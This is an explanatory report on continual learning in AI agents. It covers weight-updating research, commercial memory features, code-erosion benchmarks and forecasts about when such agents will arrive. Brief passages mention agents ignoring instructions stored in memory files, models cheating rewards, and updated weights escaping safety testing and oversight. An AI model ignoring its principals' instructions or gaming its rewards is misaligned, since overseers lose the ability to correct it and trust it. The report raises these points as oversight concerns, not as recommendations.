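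Sleep begins with consolidation. When a fast block is about to update and may lose what it recently learned, the system calculates the update but doesn't apply it yet. It adds a small group of new weights, called an expert, to the next slower block. It trains only this expert, so that the model with the pending update behaves like the model without it. It then applies the update and clears the fast block's own temporary experts for reuse.

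During consolidation, the old version of the model is the teacher and the expanded version is the student. The student writes text and learns to assign each token the probability the teacher would give it. It also trains by reinforcement learning, completing the beginnings of texts that the teacher wrote and receiving a higher reward the closer its versions are to the teacher's in meaning and wording. Consolidation therefore combines added capacity with a kind of replay in which the model itself generates the old material.

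The model then "dreams", an extension of SEAL in which it writes training examples. A random expert contributes to each example so that unrelated knowledge mixes. The system keeps the examples likely to change the model most, plus a few random ones, and trains copies of the model on them. It rewards the model for examples that improve a copy.

Behrouz and colleagues tested the framework on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On the SQuAD passages, it scored 48.9% with one passage and 46.2% with 200, compared with 46.7% and 43.2% for SEAL. Without dreaming, the single-passage score fell to 35.7%, not far above the untrained model's 31.9%. So most of the improvement came from dreaming's self-written training data, which SEAL had already introduced. With a better prompt, SEAL scored 55.6%, higher than any of the new architecture's scores, although the 55.6% comes from separate runs.

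On the small set of ARC puzzles, the score was 80%, compared with SEAL's 72.5%, a difference of three attempts out of 40. On the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, consolidation alone raised Qwen3-8B's score from 73.8% to 79.2%, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 76.4%. The extra capacity accounted for about one point of the gain.

The results on forgetting are more impressive. Google reports almost no loss on earlier languages, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, though the test again used only Manchu and Kalamang. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than in-context learning on at least one of them, so changing the weights with a poor method can be worse than leaving them unchanged.

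It isn't clear how well the framework would work after a year of nightly updates. Fast blocks can clear their temporary experts once a slower block has absorbed the knowledge, but the slowest block has no slower block to pass its knowledge to. Its extra capacity is a fixed reserve of dormant weights, which would presumably fill up eventually. Search Engine Journal points out that the architecture and training rules are also fixed, which makes the framework less dramatic than some popular accounts of a model that makes itself smarter.

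### Learning in context to protect the weights

Other attempts keep the architecture and use the model's in-context abilities to guide its training. In self-distillation, one copy of a model gets useful information in its context window, such as a demonstration, and teaches a copy that doesn't have it. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found less forgetting with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method on an agent's past interactions, then repeats the process with the updated agent. This is close to what the strongest reading requires and relies mostly on existing techniques.

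But Behrouz and colleagues cite evidence that self-distillation can fail badly. In one 2026 study, the teacher's extra information made the student express less uncertainty while reasoning. The student improved quickly on familiar problems, but its performance on unfamiliar ones fell by up to 40%. Other groups found that repeated rounds could make training collapse, and an agent that learns every day would go through many rounds.

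Context could also help a model direct its weight updates. If a model can tell from its context which task it is doing, training can change the weights that matter for that task and leave the others alone. In the toy model, the context would show that the build has no tests, so training could adjust the third weight and leave the first two at 5. Stephanie Chan presented tests of this idea in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. The talk's abstract gives no figures, so it is uncertain how much context reduces forgetting.

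If Chan is right, the choice between learning in context and learning in weights is partly a false one. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues start from the same idea in their March 2026 position paper, *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, and argue that neither kind of learning is enough by itself. They cite the familiar problems of overgrown memory and forgetting, and add that an agent with fixed weights can't adapt if its work changes fundamentally.

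The proposed design has a core model with a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory for experience. The agent learns quickly by retrieving past experience into its working memory. Occasionally, when it has no outside work, it reviews its long-term memory and trains general lessons into the core model. For the coding agent, the location of one company's build cache would stay in long-term memory. After dozens of failed builds, training might give the core model a general habit of trying reversible steps before it edits anything.

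This division is sensible because the habit will still be useful if the cache moves next month. However, the position paper only proposes the design and doesn't test it. It also leaves open how an agent should decide when to consolidate and which lessons are general enough. Small models made these same judgements poorly when they wrote notes, and a bad judgement would be harder to correct in the weights than in notes.

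### Do weights add anything that notes can't?

To test SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the base model could already understand in its context window, then took them away. The 47% therefore shows how much of a text a model can retain in its weights. That is useful to know, but it isn't an advantage over notes, because an agent with the passage in a file could open it. The test is not the like-for-like comparison of notes and weights that Xu and colleagues proposed.

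The language test comes closer because the in-context learner had the same material as Hope. But the in-context learner couldn't save the material for one language in a file and reopen it when needed, as an agent with external memory could. The test therefore shows that updating weights can be better than keeping everything in the context window.

The best evidence for Hope comes from questions about long documents, including patient records of 5,000 to 7,000 words. Hope outperformed a model that relied only on its context. Both had the text, so the weight updates apparently helped Hope use text it could already see. Another test used facts hidden in up to ten million tokens of text. Hope stayed accurate at that length, while a Llama model with a search tool got worse as the text grew. However, Hope had trained on the benchmark's training material, and small models, including Hope, did much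 worse without that training.

Continual-ARC adds a comparison between training and actual notes. A 9-billion-parameter model generalised to unfamiliar puzzles only after training. Together, these results make it plausible that weight updates help with general skills, at least for small models.

The weight-updating experiments provide much less evidence about leading models, because they used models of at most 9 billion parameters, which are poor at writing and using notes. The strongest results for notes come from models such as Claude Opus 5.5, whose weights outsiders can't train. The most important comparison is between good notes and good weight updates on the same leading model, and only that model's developer could make it.

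Notes have a clear advantage for a single fact. An agent can use a note about the build cache as soon as it reads it, whereas training directly on a passage raised accuracy by less than one point in the SEAL experiment. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) estimates that models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as humans during training. It says AI companies are currently betting on accepting that inefficiency once, before release, and relying on ever longer contexts afterwards.

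### A different model for every user

Even an algorithm that never forgot anything would be awkward to offer as a product, because each user would need their own weights. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so separate copies for a million users would take 16 petabytes. A company would instead store a small set of added weights for each user. If these came to 1% of the model, they would take 160 megabytes per user, or 160 terabytes for a million users. The notes that Fable 5 kept while playing *Pokémon Red* took about 43 kilobytes, roughly 3,700 times less than one user's added weights.

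Updating the weights also takes time. Training and testing one self-edit in SEAL took 30 to 45 seconds on a machine with two high-end chips. If each of a million users needed one 30-second update a day, about 350 such machines would have to run around the clock. Leading models are far larger than SEAL's, so their updates would take more computation. A developer could avoid most of this computation by updating one set of weights for everybody, but then one customer's private information could reach another, and a lesson about where one customer keeps its cache would be wrong for most of the others.

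A lesson stored in the weights is harder to undo than one stored in a file. One edit could fix the false note about the Pokémon Center, because the mistake was in one place and anyone could read it. An operator can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but that also removes everything the model has learned since. Keeping each update in its own expert would help, because the operator could switch off only the faulty one, but this no longer works once a later sleep phase has blended that update with other knowledge.

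Safety testing may be the most serious obstacle. Developers usually test a model before release and assume the results still apply to the model people use. Chan warns that many evaluation and alignment techniques depend on a single, static base model. After the first night's update, the test results would be for an earlier version. If every user had separate weights, the developer would have a million versions to test. Goodhart similarly says in the IBM article that users trust a model partly because it works the same way today as it did yesterday.

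Notes don't avoid this problem entirely, since two copies of the same model can behave differently if their memory files differ. But a tester can delete the files, try the model with and without them, or read them directly, whereas nobody can yet read a change in the weights that way.

A more cautious approach is to collect experience from use, train on it between releases and test each new version before anyone relies on it. This needs no new architecture. The developer still has to prevent forgetting, but replay is easier here because the developer has the original training data. Whether this counts as learning in use depends on how long people are willing to wait for the agent to learn. An agent that gets new weights every week could pick up general skills from last week's work, but it would still need a note to remember a build error from this morning.

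## What agents with memory do in everyday use

The memory features that AI companies sell mostly store text outside the model, so customers are already finding out how much agents can do with stored notes. The customers' work is messier than any benchmark, but most published results come from the companies selling the features.

### What the companies released

Anthropic released its memory tool in September 2025 together with context editing, which clears old tool results from the context window when it is nearly full. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that the two features together improved performance by 39% on an internal test of multi-step searches, and that context editing alone improved it by 29%. The memory tool therefore added about 8% to the performance of an agent with context editing (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08), and most of the improvement came from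 the harness's rule for clearing old results. These figures don't show that the agent searched any better the next time, because notes can also help within a single long search.

Later products added shared stores, offline review and agents that run all day. They divide the decisions between harness and model in different ways:

| Feature | Released | Decided by the harness or its operator | Decided by the model |
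|---|---|---|---|
| Context editing | September 2025 | When to clear old tool results | Nothing |
| Memory tool | September 2025 | That the model checks its notes first | Which notes to open, write, edit or delete |
| Memory for Managed Agents | April 2026 | Who can read or change each store | What to record and look up |
| Offline review (preview) | May 2026 | When it runs, and whether a person approves the changes | Which patterns to keep and how to reorganise the notes |
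| Dots | September 2026 | Which actions need the user's approval | What to research when it has no task |

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Memory tool*, includes an instruction that the harness adds to every system prompt. It tells the model to view its memory directory before doing anything else, and to record its progress because the context window might be reset at any moment. This rule is sensible when checking the directory takes seconds and forgetting a fix wastes forty minutes. But an agent that follows it decides only which files to open, not when to consult its memory.

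Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs the harness for its customers. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, several agents can share one memory store. A company might let them all read a common set of files but write only to the files of a particular user. A log records which agent and session produced each memory, which makes a bad one easier to trace, and the developer can undo it by restoring an earlier version.

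Google's closest equivalent for developers is Memory Bank. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* describes two ways of writing to it. The harness can have a language model extract facts at fixed points, such as the end of each session, or the agent can decide what to write and when. In both cases, the developer can set an expiry date for the memories. *Introducing Managed Agents in the Gemini API* (Çevik and Schmid, 2026) describes agents that Google also runs for developers. Each agent works in a temporary Linux environment, with instructions and skills that the developer keeps in files.

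The newest products are personal agents that run continuously. OpenAI announced Dots, which each have their own cloud computer, on 29 September 2026 in *Introducing dots*. In the Japanese version, *dots のご紹介*, OpenAI promises that a Dot keeps learning from feedback and picks up its user's preferences and standards. The user sets which actions a Dot can take alone, which need approval and which it can't take at all, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that a Dot can carry a project from ChatGPT to Slack, and that Dots stumbled a few times in the live demonstration.

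Google had announced a similar agent, Gemini Spark, in May. Engadget's *Google's Gemini Spark is an agentic AI assistant* reports that it handles recurring jobs, such as checking credit card bills for hidden fees every month, and asks before it spends money or sends emails. By late July, Google was offering it to some paying subscribers in most of the world, but not in the European Economic Area or the UK, according to *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026). Google also promises that Spark gets better at matching its user's preferences the more they use it, according to Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you*. A well-kept file of preferences would be enough to fulfill either company's promise, so neither promise implies that any weights change.

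### How Claude Code remembers

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code writes four kinds of notes for itself: facts about the user, corrections, decisions about the project, and places to find information. Each note has its own file and a line in an index called MEMORY.md.

The harness loads at most 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index at the start of a session. This is roughly 6,000 tokens, less than 1% of a million-token window. The model opens a note's file only when it needs the information, so a badly worded line in the index can keep it from opening a good note.

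The harness measures the index after each change. If the index is close to a limit, the harness reminds the model to merge entries or drop old ones. If the index is over the limit, the harness saves the change but returns an error, because the next session won't load anything past the limit. An agent that saved one note every working day would reach 200 lines in under a year. The harness also records when the model last changed each note, which helps the model judge whether the note is out of date.

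This system might not save the lesson about the build cache. The documentation says that Claude skips anything it can work out from the codebase, and gives debugging fixes as an example. That makes sense if the fix changed the code, because Claude can read the corrected version in the next session. But deleting a stale cache changes no code, so Claude would find no trace of the fix. The user can ask Claude to remember it, or add it to the instructions in CLAUDE.md. Anthropic recommends adding an instruction to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, but by then the cache problem has taken up eighty minutes.

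Claude Code updates its own state in the weakest sense, which only requires an agent to edit text that it later reads. It decides whether anything in a session is worth saving and which notes to open later, and people pay to use it. None of this required a new method. Everyday use provides much less evidence on whether the notes make it better at its work.

### What customers report

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents at Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, completed about six times as many tasks in Harvey's own tests once they had offline review. The agents remembered workarounds for particular file types and tools from one session to the next.

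A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so a sixfold rise means the agents had been completing at most 17% of these tasks. Perhaps a few technical obstacles were blocking most of the work. If an agent can't open a certain kind of file, one short note on opening it could let it complete every task that involves such a file. Like the note about the cache, that would be valuable, but it wouldn't mean the agents had become six times better at legal work. In Anthropic's test on merger documents, a wiki added 14 percentage points to Claude's score. That test measured something different, but it probably gives a better idea of what notes add once an agent can already do the job.

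Anthropic also quotes the Japanese online retailer Rakuten, which reports 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% less delay with memory. Wisedocs says memory made its document verification 30% faster. Netflix's agents keep corrections that people make during conversations, so staff don't have to rewrite the prompts by hand.

These results are encouraging, but they are a poor measure of learning. Anthropic published them in product announcements, without giving the number of tasks or comparing the agents with identical ones whose memory had been erased. Customers with disappointing results are unlikely to appear in such announcements. A company that adopts memory may change its model, prompts and tools at about the same time. Wisedocs, for example, later reported that its document reviews ran 50% faster with another feature, in which a separate model grades each review against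 written guidelines and sends it back if it falls short. This feature can improve the work even if the agent keeps no memory between reviews.

Rakuten's 97% is especially hard to interpret. If its agents used to repeat the same few mistakes thousands of times, a few notes could remove nearly all of them. If the errors were all different, the agents would have had to generalise to achieve the same reduction, which would be far more impressive.

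### Notes that go out of date

OpenAI has deployed memory to more people than anyone else. ChatGPT began saving memories in April 2024, mostly when a user asked it to. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which introduced a new version of the memory feature in 2026, reports that many of these memories became incorrect or irrelevant over time.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user on a trip to Singapore asks for a dinner recommendation there. After the trip, the user asks where to get a takeaway that night, and ChatGPT suggests places that are open at 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore. ChatGPT's note about the trip was correct when written, and nothing in the new request contradicted it, so an agent could avoid this mistake only by recognizing that the trip might have ended.

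The new version of ChatGPT's memory reviews past conversations in the background and changes, for example, "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July 2026". In its own evaluation, OpenAI found that the new version also improves ChatGPT's recall of relevant facts about the user.

Background review also makes some mistakes harder for users to find. ChatGPT now remembers things it inferred as well as things the user told it, and its summary page may not show all of them, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. A Claude Code user, by contrast, can open the notes and delete a wrong one.

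Expiry dates like those in Memory Bank are a cruder remedy. A 30-day limit would delete the note about the Singapore trip, but it would also delete a note about a nut allergy unless someone had set a different limit for it. Expiry dates also don't help with notes that were false from the start. Google Cloud warns that an agent may act on such notes in later sessions, whether they got there by accident or through an attack.

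Compaction causes a different problem, because the agent may never have saved the information in a note. If a user tells Claude Code in the morning not to touch the payments folder, the summary that replaces the conversation at noon may omit that instruction. Anthropic advises moving such instructions into CLAUDE.md, because the harness rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md file from disk after each compaction. However, the model treats instructions in that file as guidance and may not follow them. A user who needs a step to happen before every commit has to set up the harness to run it automatically.

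Claude Code also deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes. Once a transcript is gone, a later review would have to check a note against the project as it is now, unlike the review that corrected the false note about Mt. Moon. A reviewer can check a folder name this way, but not the reason behind a decision.

### Code that gets worse with every change

A programming agent's largest store of past work is the code it has already written. Amodei argued that a model can make up for a lack of experience by reading a codebase into its context. That depends on the code being good enough to build on. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SlopCodeBench* by making agents extend their own programs.

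The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into a total of 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches Python files. Later checkpoints require the program to support other languages, search by code structure, and make corrections automatically. An agent that built its program around Python has to rework much of it at the second checkpoint, and again at the fifth. The agent starts each checkpoint in a new session with only the working folder, and it never sees the tests.

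Orlanski and colleagues also measured *erosion*, the tendency of a program's complexity to pile up in a few large functions. Each function *f* gets a mass:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

Here *CC* is the number of independent paths through the function, which increases with every "if", and *SLOC* is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a *CC* above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and two with 5 paths and 25 lines each. Their masses are 200, 25 and 25, so erosion is 200/250, or 0.8. If the agent split the large function into four small ones like the other two, erosion would fall to zero.

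Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs. In one problem, the main function Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, because the model copied the same branches for each of seven options instead of writing a helper. The average cost per checkpoint more than doubled from the first to the last, although the programs also grew.

No agent passed every test for any problem from start to finish. Newer models have improved on some measures, as Snorkel AI's leaderboard shows:

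| Model | All tests passed | Core tests passed | Erosion | Redundant code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 16% |

The first two columns show the share of checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra passed all the tests at 32 of the 196 checkpoints, only three more than GPT-5.5. It wrote half as much redundant code, but its erosion was slightly higher. Passing every test is a strict standard because tests from earlier checkpoints still count, so one uncorrected mistake can cause every later checkpoint to fail.

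People's code also deteriorates, but less. Erosion averaged 0.34 across 473 open-source Python projects, half the agents' average of 0.68 in the original study, and rose over time in 53% of the projects. These averages are easier to compare than the rates of decline, because a checkpoint and a programmer's saved change may represent very different amounts of work.

Better instructions helped the agents start well but mostly didn't stop the decline. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid reduced GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, lower than in the human projects. But the share of checkpoints where it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. With this prompt, only GPT-5.4 produced better code at the end than at the beginning.

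The problem may be less severe in real projects than in the benchmark, because users report bugs and can ask an agent to tidy its code. The agents also had less memory than in normal use. Claude Code stores its notes outside the working folder, so the notes wouldn't have survived from one checkpoint to the next. Notes about why the program is structured as it is might slow the decline, which would be easy to test by running the benchmark with and without them.

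### Agents that manage a shop or a café

Running a business is a harder test of memory than programming, because much of the relevant information is never in one place. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) describes a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. In other experiments, agents organise live events together, as in the AI Village, or run simulated vending machine businesses. Wiblin considers these odd experiments the best attempts so far to measure how much worse models do at messy work than at well-defined tasks. He concluded in July 2026 that models still struggled with complex real-world work.

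An AI agent managing a café needs every kind of memory that has caused problems in other settings. It has to remember what it promised an employee three weeks ago, update a price when a supplier raises it, and notice that last month's permit is about to expire. It also often gets no clear feedback. If sales fall, the cause could be a bad decision, the weather or a new competitor, and if the agent records the wrong cause, that note will mislead it for months.

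For the same reason, these trials can't easily show how much an agent learns. If the café does better in its third month, the manager may have learned from its notes, the developer may have released a better model, or the café may have gained regular customers. Measuring the gain from learning would require a second café with the same staff and customers, whose manager lost its notes every night. A vending machine simulator can provide that comparison, but only with simulated customers.

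## What forecasters and developers infer about timing

Whether existing methods are enough partly determines how soon developers can build agents that learn on the job. If the methods are enough, developers can plan the remaining work of building training tasks, improving harnesses and adding computing power. Otherwise, the timing depends on a discovery that nobody can schedule.

### How belief in existing methods changes a forecast

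A forecaster who isn't sure which case holds can average the two:

$$P = p\,a + (1-p)\,b = b + p\,(a-b)$$

Here *P* is the chance that such agents exist by some date, and *p* is the chance that existing methods suffice. The agents arrive by that date with probability *a* if the methods suffice and *b* if they don't. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2. A forecaster who sets *p* at 0.3 then gets *P* = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and one who sets *p* at 0.7 gets 0.62. Their forecasts could therefore differ by 24 percentage points even if they agreed on *a* and *b*.

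The gap between the two forecasts shrinks if a discovery is likely to come quickly. Someone who expects AI systems to speed up AI research might raise *b* to 0.5. The forecasts then become 59% and 71%, so the dispute about methods changes the forecast by half as much.

If the date passes without such agents, that is evidence against existing methods. With the original numbers, Bayes' rule lowers a 70% belief that these methods suffice to 37%. Such a date could fall around 2030. In the June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel points out that the computing power used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, and that limits on chips, power and money will end this growth by about the end of the decade. If more training of the present kind is enough, such agents should probably appear before then.

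### Three dates that are easy to confuse

These forecasts aren't always about the same kind of agent. Claude Code already manages its own memory, deciding what to save and which notes to open. It is harder to show that an agent reliably improves at its job. Agents have made clear gains in tests with good feedback, but the published results from ordinary work lack a comparison with an identical agent whose memory was wiped.

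A third matter is general human-level AI, which Patel defines in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that even Amodei said in early 2026 that it hadn't arrived, and that everyone would know if it had.

Patel thinks AI must learn on the job before it can reach that level, because so much of any job is specific to one company. Amodei thinks this matters less. On the Big Technology Podcast (2025), he argued that ten million Nobel-level biologists who could never read a new textbook would still make many breakthroughs. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people do.

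Greenblatt also argues that human-level learning and superhuman AI might arrive close together. He estimates that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations of computation, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could use the extra computation to learn far more. But an agent could improve reliably at its job long before it learned that efficiently, so this reasoning doesn't apply to every agent that keeps useful notes.

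### The dated forecasts

A few predictions from 2025 and early 2026 show much of the disagreement. Transformer quotes one by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) recounts another by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, gave a date in reply to Patel's June essay.

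| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | What it was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2028 that AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish | A week of varied computer work |
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person | Improvement on the job, at human level |
| *AI 2027* co-author | June 2025 | Even odds on such learning by the end of 2028 | The same, eventually through weights |
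| Amodei | July 2025 | Continual learning is easier than it seems | Improvement, through context or weights |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents need another decade | Agents that work at all |
| Patel | December 2025 | An early version in 2026, human level 5 to 10 years later | Improvement on the job |
| Douglas | By early 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Unclear |
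| Amodei | Early 2026 | 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years | General AI at or above human level |

Readers can't tell from a date alone what a forecaster thinks of existing methods. Patel saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models, so his 2032 forecast depended on somebody finding one. He thought seven years was long enough because GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, had come out only seven years earlier. The *AI 2027* co-author also expected something better than existing methods, but thought AI would help find it.

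### Forecasters who saw a missing piece

By December 2025, Patel had found evidence for his view in AI companies' spending on practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this effort is wasted if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't.

Patel illustrated this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for every small task in every laboratory when a person can learn how their own laboratory does it.

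In *Dario Amodei*, Amodei told Patel that he expects training on a wide range of tasks to help agents generalise, so the practice environments aren't meant to teach every skill separately. His precedent is GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the internet and could handle patterns it had never seen, whereas GPT-1 had learned from a narrow set of texts and generalised poorly. The memory experiments partly support him, because models kept their habits of storing and searching when given new material. But an agent with good note-taking habits still has to learn from experience how a particular laboratory prepares its slides, and store what it learns.

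Patel forecast that in 2026 companies would release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress but well short of human ability. The forecast was close, since Anthropic released offline review in May and OpenAI promised in September that its Dots would keep learning from feedback. Neither product requires changing the weights. It is too early to judge the 2028 and 2032 dates.

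Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed later in 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a major bottleneck, according to Transformer. His view was about what is missing, and it can be right even if agents become very useful without continual learning.

Karpathy's forecast failed much sooner. In October 2025, he called AI agents "slop" and thought making them work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin attributes the change largely to Claude Opus 4.5 and says that, as far as he could tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning in the meantime. Instead, more training had made each step less likely to go wrong.

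Small improvements of this kind add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. An agent can therefore become useful quite suddenly without learning anything from one task to the next.

Karpathy's reversal was about programming and doesn't refute everything he had said about learning. He also expects a major change in the algorithms behind language models, according to Transformer, and has said the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. Coding agents can be useful even if that view is correct.

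### Developers who expected less difficulty

In the July 2025 interview on the Big Technology Podcast, Amodei compared continual learning to reasoning. Reasoning had seemed a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, but developers largely overcame it by using reinforcement learning and letting models write out their thoughts. He said Anthropic might already have evidence that continual learning was similar, and he expected "scale, plus a slightly different way of thinking about things" to solve it.

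He suggested two ways to get there. The first was a much longer context window, and he saw no reason a model couldn't have one of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. The second was reinforcement learning with an inner and an outer loop, in which an agent learns within a single episode and training across many episodes improves how it learns. AgeMem's three-stage training runs are a small version of this.

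Longer windows have arrived more slowly than that suggests. Claude Opus 4.6's million-token window holds less than a hundredth of what a person hears in a lifetime. Anthropic's results with notes fit his forecast better, because newer models kept more reliable notes and nothing Anthropic has published suggests this required a new method.

Douglas's forecast is hard to score because nobody defined "satisfying". If it means that agents manage their own memory and perform better because of it, they made enough progress in 2026 that one could reasonably call the forecast correct. But Transformer treats learning as a change in the weights, and by that definition the forecast had not come true by early December, because leading models still had frozen weights after release and Google had tested its sleep framework only on small models. The forecast also fails by Patel's standard, since no published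 result shows an agent learning a job over six months the way a human employee would.

In early 2026, Amodei gave a 90% chance to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and expected AI to do software engineering from end to end in one or two years. His main remaining doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Learning on the job has the same problem, because most work isn't scored.

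### Whether learning could arrive suddenly

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, argues that continual learning could arrive sooner than people commonly assume. An overhang is ability that goes unused because one part is missing. The essay points out that models already have two kinds of superhuman memory. Their weights hold more facts than anyone could learn in several lifetimes, and their context windows hold hundreds of pages. But nothing moves from the context window into the weights. If Google's Titans or Hope, or a later technique, made that transfer work at full scale, models might improve very quickly because everything else is already in place.

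The essay compares this with the effect of reinforcement learning on *time horizons*, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months over six years, and about every four to five months from 2024. Many people attribute this speedup to reinforcement learning. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the time horizon by about 11, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 64. The essay suggests that continual learning could cause another such speedup, since repeated compaction and failed retrieval hurt performance on long tasks.

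The argument depends on the techniques working at scale, and two researchers who know them well are cautious. Transformer reports that when an investor asked Ali Behrouz, who led the work on Nested Learning, how far it had brought the field, he said it might be enough but he doubted it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought Hope probably just made a model "forget a little bit less". In his view, an agent that learned like a person would also have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

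One commenter on the essay thought the bottleneck was data. Titans might already be capable of crude continual learning, but nobody would know, because developers train models on books, documents and snippets joined together. Such texts seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and doing better next time. The commenter thought developers could collect better data, build the tendency to learn into the architecture, or use reinforcement learning on tasks that an agent can't do well without learning. Reinforcement learning would be expensive and would need open-ended tasks whose rewards a model can't cheat.

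Seth Herd, who writes about aligning AI systems that learn, replied that the data could come from an agent's own sessions, which contain failures and feedback, and that a developer could select the parts worth learning. He agreed that data for teaching a model *how* to learn is scarce. The two replies are fairly compatible, because a model that doesn't yet learn well from its failures needs training before its own sessions can help it much.

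Herd thinks partial methods may be enough. Nobody knows how good continual learning has to be before it changes the pace of progress, and he thinks it might take a lot or only a little. A developer could cheaply fine-tune a model on selected experiences and store the result in a removable set of added weights, which would leave the model's original abilities intact. He isn't sure how well this would work, but it could help with what he calls the "perpetual first-day intern", an AI that never learns how an organisation gets things done.

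Herd also argues that an AI might exceed human ability without "real" continual learning, by managing its context well. He expects both this approach and simple fine-tuning to run into limits, which might make progress more gradual. So on his view, an agent could appear early by combining several mediocre methods, even if no single method would convince a sceptic.

Patel also expects gradual progress, though over a longer period. In his December essay, he compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers have been improving since. He expects that a company that makes initial progress will release it and that competitors will soon work out how to copy it. The evidence since the essay favours a gradual path. Memory features improved steadily during 2026, and nobody has published a version of Hope close in size to a leading model.

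### Whether AI could find the missing method

Even if existing methods fall short, better ones might arrive soon if AI does much of the research. The *AI 2027* co-author expected developers to begin with a crude solution, fine-tuning models again every week and later every day, partly on experience from real jobs. Once AI had automated most coding and could help analyse experiments, research would speed up and produce something better. On this view, progress that would take 5 to 15 years at the present pace might take one to three.

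Patel finds this implausible because the automated researchers would have to discover how learning works while lacking an ability that children have. He compares it to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. The co-author replies that the automated researchers don't need that ability themselves and only have to make the usual process of research much faster.

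The evidence is mixed. Wiblin reports that by mid-2026 Claude was writing 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic also gave its Mythos model past research decisions to reconsider. The model proposed a better direction 64% of the time when the human had taken a wrong turn, but only 20% of the time when the human had made a strong choice. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced in their first tests.

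In mathematics, by contrast, AI seems to have progressed faster than researchers expected. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, although formal validation could take several years. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

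A better way to learn is probably harder to check than a proof but easier to check than an open-ended research paper. Researchers can test a candidate method by measuring the gain, so they have a score to aim for. But a test that covers months of work and a full-sized model would be slow and expensive, whereas a computer can check a proof quickly. Wiblin likewise warns that access to chips could limit progress even if AI replaced every researcher. The results in mathematics are a reason to raise *b* in the mixture, but not very far, given the cost of experiments.

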